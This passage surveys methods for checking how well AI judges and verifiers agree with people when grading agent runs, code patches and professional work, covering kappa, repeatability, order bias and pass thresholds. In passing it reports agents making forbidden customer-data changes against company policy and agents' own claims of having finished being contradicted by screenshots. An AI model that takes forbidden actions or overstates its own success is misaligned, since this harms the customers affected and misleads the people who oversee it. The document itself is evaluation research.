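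A single study can also calculate kappa and raw agreement on different cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. It used three sets of text answers, none of them agent runs: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by expert preference; JudgeBench, with 350 items with objectively correct labels; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

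Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77 for 84.9% raw agreement. Most of the gap probably arises because their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, which are hard for judges to match. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge had 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.90.

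The comparison across benchmarks uses kappa throughout, so this problem doesn't affect it. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, all between 0.38 and 0.51. But a judge that predicts people's preferences well may also be poor at recognizing correct answers, which usually matters more when evaluating agents.

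### Graded scores

Some evaluators give grades instead of verdicts, and researchers often compare grades with Pearson's correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x} \cdot \frac{y_i - \bar{y}}{\sigma_y}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two raters' scores for run $i$, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. The formula uses only each score's distance from its own rater's average. Suppose people give four runs 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge's average is also one point higher, so the distances are the same for both raters and the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge scores every run one point too high. If the pass mark is 4, people pass one run and the judge passes two.

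Several other measures reveal the leniency. The mean signed difference (+1 in this case) shows its direction, and the mean absolute error (also 1) shows how far a typical grade is from the reference. The concordance correlation coefficient combines correlation with a penalty for different averages and spreads:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r \sigma_x \sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

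It equals 0.71 for the four runs. Another option is weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Correlation is still enough if developers only need to rank runs and the judge is equally lenient towards all of them.

A judge's grades can correlate strongly with people's grades without matching them closely. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents to answer questions. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also matched people's grades at least about as closely as people matched one another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller test on student essays graded from 1 to 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a correlation of 0.90, yet its grades were off by almost half a point on average. GPT-4o's correlation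 was only slightly higher, at 0.96, but its average error was half as large.

### Repeatability

A judge is repeatable if its verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Developers can test this by calling it again with identical input, rewording its instructions, reversing the order of two answers, or padding an answer with text that adds nothing. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

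*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines an item's flip rate as the share of pairs of identical calls to the judge that give different verdicts. If ten calls produce seven passes and three failures, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average across items.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero makes verdicts more consistent, but often not identical as many developers expect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation may come from how cloud services process many requests together, although neither that study nor Ayyagari's isolated the cause.

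Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on answers to chat prompts. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 5%, but its flips were concentrated in a minority of close comparisons. Where its verdict changed at least once, two calls disagreed about 40% of the time. Its ranking of the ten judged models hardly changed because flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

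*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found the same contrast when GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the run moved the total score by about one point out of 100 but changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Developers can tolerate this if they need only the total, but not if they use individual verdicts to select training data. The 21.2% figure is much higher than Ayyagari's, partly because the two models were almost evenly matched and partly because Yorke combined two five-level verdicts for each prompt, so small shifts could turn a tie into a win.

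Rewording adds further changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items under two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each version unchanged, so they could subtract ordinary variation:

$$\text{cost of rewording} = \text{agreement on a repeat} - \text{agreement across wordings}$$

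Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by about 3 to 6 points on tasks with only two possible answers. Repeating an identical call is therefore not enough to test a judge's consistency. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating of every summary on a second identical call but changed a third of its ratings when the instructions were reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the paired instructions for matching answer options and direction, but nobody independently confirmed that every pair required exactly the same judgment, so some of the drop may reflect small differences in meaning.

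Instructions that produce more repeatable verdicts aren't always better. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped several related instructions, the share of prompts whose verdict changed on a repeat fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But ties between answers rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which partly explains why the verdicts were steadier.

### Order and length

Reversing two answers shouldn't change which one is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The 14.7% belonged to MiniMax-M2.7, which was the most accurate judge on another of the study's datasets. (Yang and colleagues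 also studied what happens when developers upgrade a judge or combine the votes of several.)

Across eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar changed fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped (correlation −0.96). This doesn't show that better accuracy removes order bias, since eight models from two families on one dataset could share other features. The raw figure for changed verdicts also includes any that would have changed on a second call in the original order. Still, it is large enough that developers who compare answers should use both orders, or at least randomize the order so that the bias doesn't consistently help one model.

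Yang and colleagues tested length bias by adding fixed, harmless padding to answers. The measured effect was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they take as evidence that length bias has become small.

The near-zero correlation between answer length and the judge's preference is surprising. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge that usually agrees with people should also tend to choose longer answers, whatever its reason. The low correlation suggests a problem with the measure. In any case, a correlation can't show whether the judge is biased toward length or the longer answers are better. Padding answers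 is a more direct test because it makes them longer without changing their useful content.

Most evaluators of agents assess one run at a time, so presentation order matters only when a judge compares two runs. Length could affect judgments in either case, since an agent's final message may include long, confident explanations that add no evidence. Yang et al. and Norman et al. tested only text answers, so the size of these effects on agent runs is unknown.

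### Why a repeatable judge can be wrong

A judge with poor repeatability must make some errors, because when two calls give opposite verdicts on the same run, one of them is wrong. If the verdict flips on 10% of runs, the judge must be wrong at least 5% of the time on average. A repeatable judge can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time, as Im's did.

Norman and colleagues found that highly repeatable judges can still have a large position bias. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha across three to five identical runs, and position bias as how far the share of comparisons won by the first-shown answer was from one half. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge, at 0.992, and also the largest position bias, at 0.192. On JudgeBench, it changed 37% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and its kappa with the correct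 labels was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.958, but its position bias was only 0.004. The researchers turned off or limited the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the models might behave differently with it on.

They therefore recommend testing repeatability and position bias together, and measuring chance-corrected agreement on at least two kinds of benchmark. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes the underlying statistical point that reliability analysis misses systematic bias because it measures only variation.

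A judge's agreement with labels can be misleading if simple cues predict the labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that rules that ignored the quality the labels were meant to measure reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Developers can check for this problem by changing something in the input that should alter the verdict and seeing whether it does. This would catch a judge that ignores its input, which repeatability tests would miss.

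Dev and colleagues applied such a test to agents. They used a model to edit transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, so that 16 violated the scoring criteria and another 16 met them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 transcripts that met the criteria but only 11 of the 16 violations. GPT-4o correctly judged 15 and 14, respectively. The samples are too small to rank the models. People also had to revise 14 of the 16 violation transcripts because the editing model's safety restrictions interfered. For the restaurant agent, the equivalent test would change only the submitted date, from 13 June to 12 June. The judge should fail the original and pass the edited version. If it passes both, it probably isn't checking the date.

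## How closely current evaluators match people on agent tasks

AGENTREWARDBENCH, which Lù and colleagues published in April 2025, was the first benchmark for judges of web agents. It compared expert labels on 1,302 runs with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the rule-based checks that came with the tasks. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the agent's steps and a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a sensitivity (also called recall) of 83.1%. The rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a sensitivity of only 55.9%, so they missed almost half of the runs that experts considered successful.

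The judges were somewhat better than their precision suggests, because experts marked only 27% of the runs as successes and precision falls when successes are rare. If the share was similar in the runs used to test the judges, the GPT-4o judge passed about 14% of failed runs and the rules about 4%. The GPT-4o judge's precision also varied by task, from 94.6% on basic jobs in office software to 63.0% on tasks that depend on images. Judges did far worse at identifying side effects. According to the experts, over 90% of the runs that a GPT-4o mini judge flagged for side effects had none.

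These models are now old, and an expert later disputed some of the success labels. Newer evaluators do better, mostly because they mark fewer failed runs as successes, but how much better depends on the tasks and on whose judgments they are compared with.

### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers and a partner company described the Universal Verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It splits the judgment of a run into many smaller judgments. It would judge the restaurant booking roughly as follows.

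1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run: the right restaurant, date, time and party size. When one call both wrote and scored the criteria, the model tended to write ones that suited what the agent had done. Models also added requirements that the user never stated, so the instructions forbid this.
2. The verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. An image of the calendar is then available for the date criterion even if it comes from the middle of a long run.
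3. It scores the criteria from the record of actions, then again with the screenshots. Where the two conflict, the screenshots override the agent's claims. It also drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as a second choice that the agent never needed.
4. A separate pass looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. Nobody can list all of these in advance.
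5. The verifier gives a process score and, separately, a yes-or-no outcome.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. If each of the four criteria were worth one point, the Saturday booking would earn 0.75 for process and fail on outcome. Criteria must not overlap, or an agent would lose points several times for one early mistake. The researchers informally estimate that better criteria alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

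The verifier was compared with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its full list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. The table shows agreement on outcomes. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that the evaluator marks as failed.

| | Kappa, 140 runs | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 runs | False positives | False negatives |
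|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |

The 106 runs are the cleaner test because the developer didn't use them for tuning, although annotators revised the labels after reading the verifier's reasoning. On these runs, the verifier marked far fewer failed runs as successful than competing evaluators did, but it also marked about a third of the successful runs as failures.

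That last estimate rests on very few runs. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded and that the verifier wrongly failed about six of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 56%. The verifier passed about 12 successful runs and seven failed ones, so its precision was below two thirds. On the 140 runs, where more than half succeeded, its precision was close to 99%. An evaluator with an 8% false positive rate would therefore still have fallen short of 70% precision on a weak agent, as the judges of 2025 did.

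Process verdicts matched people less well. On the 106 runs, kappa was 0.43, with 20% false positives and 29% false negatives. The process labels were also less consistent, which probably explains some of the lower agreement.

The choice of evaluator can greatly change an agent's reported success rate. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small model that operates a browser, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent built on GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. Nobody labelled these runs by hand, so the verifier's lower figures aren't necessarily right. They are probably too low if it fails a third of good runs here too.

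### Does the design or the model matter more?

The researchers attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage mainly to its design. When they ran the two older judges on the same model, GPT-5.2, their kappa stayed at 0.43 or below on both sets of runs.

Results for smartphone agents seem to differ. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues released MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each run and discussed any disagreements. The researchers then tested six judging methods with five models each. Their own simple method gives the model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots in order, and instructs it to focus on the outcome. This method had the highest accuracy, 90.9%, when used with Gemini 3 Flash.

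The simple judge scored 90.8% with GPT-5-mini, while a method that marks the agent's taps on every screenshot and follows detailed guidelines scored 90.6%. Across 25 comparisons with more specialized methods, the simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge, tested separately, scored 3.1 points lower.

Across all six methods, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. Those two methods were variants of one design. One saw only the final screen, and the other checked a list of intermediate goals. A bad method can therefore make a judge much less accurate, but among reasonable methods the choice of model matters more.

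This conflicts less with the Universal Verifier's results than it may seem to, since both studies found that judges need evidence from the whole run. The Universal Verifier's developers wrote the standard behind the 140 labels and built it into the verifier, but the older judges never received it. Some of the apparent advantage of the verifier's design may therefore come from knowing the standard. Judges in the phone study needed to know less about the labels, because annotators gave a simpler verdict on whether the task had succeeded.

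The simple judge's accuracy on phone tasks isn't directly comparable with the Universal Verifier's on web tasks. On a balanced set of runs, the simple judge's 90.9% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82, well above the Universal Verifier's 0.58 to 0.64. But phone tasks may be easier to judge, and nobody has published results for both evaluators on the same runs. Running the simple judge on the 106 web runs, with the labelling rules in its instructions, would be an inexpensive way to separate the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the tasks.

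Judges with high overall accuracy can also err in opposite directions depending on the model they use, even when the method stays the same. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges marked a successful run as a failure, often because they relied too heavily on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and in 71 the judges marked a failed run as a success, typically because they overlooked a condition, such as a request for the *nearest* car park, or accepted half-finished work.

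### Inspecting the application and declining to decide

Some facts don't appear in any screenshot, so a judge can't find them by choosing screenshots better. *VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, can query files, databases and settings after the agent has stopped. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. In a live environment, it can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data but needs two separate checks to reject one. It never counts the agent's own statement that it has finished as confirmation. If an essential requirement remains unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains.

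In one case, a user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two simpler evaluators passed the run, but VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, found the extra clips and failed the run.

The researchers compared it with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a program that a model wrote to check each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Abstentions count as failing verdicts in every column of the table except the last two.

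| Environment | False positives: screenshot judge | False positives: generated program | False positives: VeriCUA | Accuracy: VeriCUA | Share of runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

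VeriCUA had the fewest false positives in every environment. Its result on ScienceBoard is more impressive than its accuracy suggests, because agents succeeded on only 23.7% of tasks there. An evaluator that marked every run as a failure would have been 76.3% accurate, and the generated program was barely better, at 76.9%. But VeriCUA passed only 60% of the successful ScienceBoard runs, partly because it left 30% of all runs undecided.

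Accuracy on decided runs excludes the runs on which VeriCUA abstained, which are probably harder. A developer collecting clean training examples can discard those runs, but discarding them could bias a measured success rate, because they may succeed more or less often than the others.

Access to stored data accounts for much of the improvement. In the AndroidWorld test, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. Its sensitivity rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and it wrongly passed three failed runs in each case.

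The benchmarks' state checks supplied the trusted verdicts in these tests, but they also make mistakes. According to the researchers, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successful runs that the official check had wrongly failed. If so, its actual false positive rate there was probably well below 13.9%. But the researchers report no similar review of the runs where VeriCUA and the official check agreed, and both could be wrong about some of those.

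VeriCUA can also work from recordings, without an application to inspect. One test set, OSReward, contains 1,019 human-labelled runs, including a subset of 284 difficult ones. Using Gemini 3 Flash, a judge that made a single model call was 87.0% accurate on the full set, and VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate. On the difficult runs, the single-call judge scored 57.0% and VeriCUA scored 70.4%. A single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the difficult runs.

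The elaborate procedure added almost nothing on ordinary recordings but a lot on hard ones, where using a stronger model helped nearly as much. This fits the phone results, where a simple judge was hard to beat. It also suggests that an evaluator designed to inspect applications is most useful to developers when it has a live one to inspect.

### Customer service and forbidden actions

Agents that handle customers' requests can do harm while appearing to serve the customer well. In Im's tau2-bench study, published in November 2026, the highly repeatable judge agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed.

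The two people who labelled 120 of the runs by hand judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone. Im weighted their labels to represent all 2,160 runs and estimated that the agent handled the task correctly in about 57% of them.

The small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed about 97% of the correctly handled runs and about 92% of the rest. Its Youden's J was therefore only about 0.05, so its verdicts carried almost no information about whether a run was handled correctly. It matched people 58% of the time, compared with 57% for an evaluator that passed every run.

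Im then gave the full transcripts to stronger judges, with and without the policy document. The table compares these judges with the state check and the simple rule about expected database writes.

| Evaluator | Matches people on the task | Matches people on the decision to change data | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 82% | 76% | 0 | 9 |
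| Simple rule | 77% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 58% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 60% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 67% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 56% | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes (writes like the flight cancellation described earlier). With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people judged fully correct. Adding the policy made little difference for the smaller models.

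The definition of a forbidden change helps explain the rule's perfect score. Im counted a run among the 11 if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change where the task called for none, and the rule looks for exactly such changes. The rule also used information that the judges lacked, since somebody had already recorded whether each task called for a change. On a more demanding test, the full set of 53 runs in which people said the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, the rule caught 24. Most of the runs it missed involved a change that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

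Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of those 53 runs, more than the rule did, but it also marked more good runs as failures. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. They make different mistakes, so using both could help, although Im didn't test a combination.

No evaluator did well on compliance with policy. Always answering "compliant" would have matched people on 69% of runs, and none of the state check, the rule and the small judge beat that. The two annotators also struggled to agree, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after they met to clarify the question and relabelled the runs. A company may have to break its policy into specific rules that people can apply consistently before it can tell whether a judge applies them well.

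### Tests for code

Coding benchmarks usually evaluate code by running a test suite, but a project might still reject code that passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

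People also disagree about good code, so the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would count as 50%. The success rates from the tests were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

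The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches about as often as they rejected human patches. This may be false, since they could have recognized some old patches from their own projects. But the gap was similar when METR instead counted every patch that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

Only some of the rejections mean that the tests were wrong. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which are real failures that the tests missed. Others were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never designed to measure. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

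Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench required details that the task never mentioned, so they could reject correct fixes. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to produce the cleaner Verified version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that overly strict tests keep appearing because contributors write tests to confirm their own change, and another programmer may solve the same problem differently.

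METR found few valid patches that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 problems, and found valid ones for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share of such problems could be as high as about 18%. The evidence from maintainers shows clearly that tests pass code that people would reject, but it is much weaker on how often tests reject code that people would accept.

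### Professional and research work

A financial report or a slide deck has no test suite, and experts often disagree about which of two versions is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations with tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. In the main evaluation, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. One comparison takes over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

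Agreement on a comparison is $1 - |H - A|$, where $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ is the grader's. A verdict for the model's work scores 1, a verdict for the professional's scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

The gap between the grader and the experts is larger than the five-point difference suggests. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree about 50% of the time, so the grader's agreement rate was about 16 points above chance, while the experts' was about 21 points above. The low agreement between experts also makes any single expert a poor standard. A grader can hardly agree with one expert much more often than other experts do, unless it has learned that expert's preferences.

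The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that the grader may favour answers like its own, which would matter when OpenAI compares its models with competitors'. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when a task required internet access or a programming language other than Python. They recommend human experts as the main method of grading.

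Dividing a large judgment into small ones makes it easier to check. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a tree of requirements, written with the help of one of its authors, and together the trees have 8,316 requirements at the lowest level. A fresh computer runs the agent's code, so the agent can't just paste in the expected results. The judge then decides whether the submission meets each requirement, and the final score is a weighted average of those verdicts.

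On submissions that experts had graded, a judge using o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random answers. Starace and colleagues call the o3-mini judge a reasonable stand-in for a person, but that depends on whether its errors lean in one direction. Occasional strict and lenient mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but a consistently lenient judge would inflate every score. The judge also reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant to a requirement, so it may miss work in other files.

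*Idea2Plan* (2025), a later study of a related kind of work, found higher agreement. It tested judges on 30 research plans written by models. Two annotators answered the same yes-or-no questions about each plan and agreed on 88.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77, and a third person settled the disagreements. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937, though the researchers chose o4-mini for the benchmark itself. Every judge tested was lenient, wrongly marking requirements as met more often than it wrongly marked them as unmet. The judges only had to read a written plan, with no code to run or actions to follow, so the higher score doesn't show that they would grade an agent's research equally well.

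## How much agreement is enough

The Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.58 on one set of web runs, and PaperBench's o3-mini judge reached an F1 of 0.83. To decide whether to rely on either evaluator's verdicts, a developer also needs a pass mark. This can be a fixed number, the level at which people agree with one another, the result of a statistical test for replacing a human annotator, or a limit based on which errors are acceptable for the intended use.

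### Fixed thresholds

In their study of AI answers about the news, Goldfarb and colleagues required two experts to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, following Krippendorff's guidance for moderate agreement. The judge then had to reach an F1 above 0.70 against the experts' final labels. The only reason they give for 0.70 is that it indicates moderate agreement on most everyday tasks.

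Choosing an agreement threshold in advance at least stops developers from accepting whatever result they get. But a threshold of 0.70 is not based on the consequences of an error. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no universal standard for such a threshold, and that a suitable value may differ between datasets.

Whether a judge meets the 0.70 F1 threshold depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. The hypothetical judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, has an F1 of 0.69 on the agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and 0.90 on the agent that succeeds on 75%, even though its error rates are the same for both. A judge that marked every run as a success would meet the threshold if more than 54% of the runs succeeded.

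A high average score can also hide failure on rare labels. Goldfarb and colleagues' judge achieved an F1 of 0.97 on state-controlled outlets, but this average gives the common label most of the weight. If 10% of sources were state-controlled, a judge that never applied that label would still score 0.85 on this average, but only 0.47 on one that weights both labels equally. The actual judge scored 0.95 on the equal-weight average, so it did recognize the rare label, but clearing 0.70 on the weighted average would not have shown this.

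A judge can also meet its threshold when it is scored against labels that people apply inconsistently. Experts rating the political lean of answers fell just short of their agreement threshold, while the judge met its own with an F1 of 0.79. That score means little until the experts agree more closely.

Verbal bands for kappa have the same weakness. Han and colleagues use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The invented judge's kappa would be "moderate" on the first two agents and "fair" on the third, which succeeds on 95% of tasks.

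### Matching people as well as people match one another

Comparing the judge with people avoids having to choose a number for every task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues had three experts grade each answer. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. Judges first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average grade, another fixed threshold. For each judge, the researchers then averaged its kappa with the three experts and calculated a z-score:

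$$z = \frac{\bar{\kappa}_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. The researchers call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. GPT-4.5 passed with a kappa of 0.806, and GPT-4o failed with 0.728.

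With three annotators, $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair, and it can make the test very strict or very easy. Suppose the kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. Their standard deviation is 0.008, so a judge with a kappa of 0.79 fails with a z-score of −1.2. If the kappas are instead 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.12, and a judge with a kappa of 0.23 passes. Disagreement among annotators therefore lowers the passing score, because it reduces the average kappa and usually increases the standard deviation.

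The cut-off of 1 is also a choice. With a cut-off of 0.5, 18 judges would have passed, and with 1.96, 33. The published z-scores don't quite follow the formula. Qwen2.5-72B has a positive z-score of 0.14, although its kappa of 0.785 is below the human average of 0.801. Han and colleagues explain that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula uses only agreement between people, which should be the same for every model.

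Even without these problems, matching the level of agreement between people is a poor standard when people barely agree. In Im's customer-service study, a judge of policy compliance would meet it with a kappa of about 0.31, but a company could hardly rely on that judge's verdicts.

An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each make independent mistakes on 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts. They will agree on 82% of runs, while a judge that never makes a mistake will agree with each of them on 90%. A perfect judge could therefore look super-consistent. Han and colleagues also consider the possibility that such judges follow the majority and miss subtleties behind reasonable disagreement. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations, so they suggest testing judges on cases with an unambiguous right answer. Agent runs with planted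 errors could provide such cases.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues developed a statistical test for comparing an automated evaluator with people. It needs at least three annotators, preferably experts, to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With pass-or-fail labels, the test works as follows.

1. Set one annotator aside. For each run, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same verdict as this annotator, and the share who gave the same verdict as the model.
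2. Calculate the annotator's score, which is the share of runs on which the annotator matched the others at least as well as the model did. Calculate the model's score in the same way. A tie counts for both, so the two scores can add up to more than 1.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's score is higher than the annotator's score minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. The margin allows for the model being cheaper and quicker.
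4. Repeat this for every annotator. Then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
5. Count the annotators that the model beats. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose an annotator scores 0.92, the model scores 0.86 and the margin is 0.15. The annotator did better on 14% of runs, the model did better on 8%, and they tied on the other 78%. The difference between the scores is 0.06. With 100 runs, its standard error is about 0.047, so

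$$t = \frac{0.06 - 0.15}{0.047} \approx -1.9$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.03, so the model beats this annotator. With 40 runs and the same scores, the standard error is 0.074 and the p-value is about 0.12, so the model does not beat the annotator.

Neither result is corrected for multiple tests. With three annotators, the correction requires a p-value of 0.027 or less even in the most favourable case. The unrounded p-value for 100 runs is 0.0285, so the model would narrowly miss that threshold. If all three comparisons gave the same result, about 110 runs would be enough.

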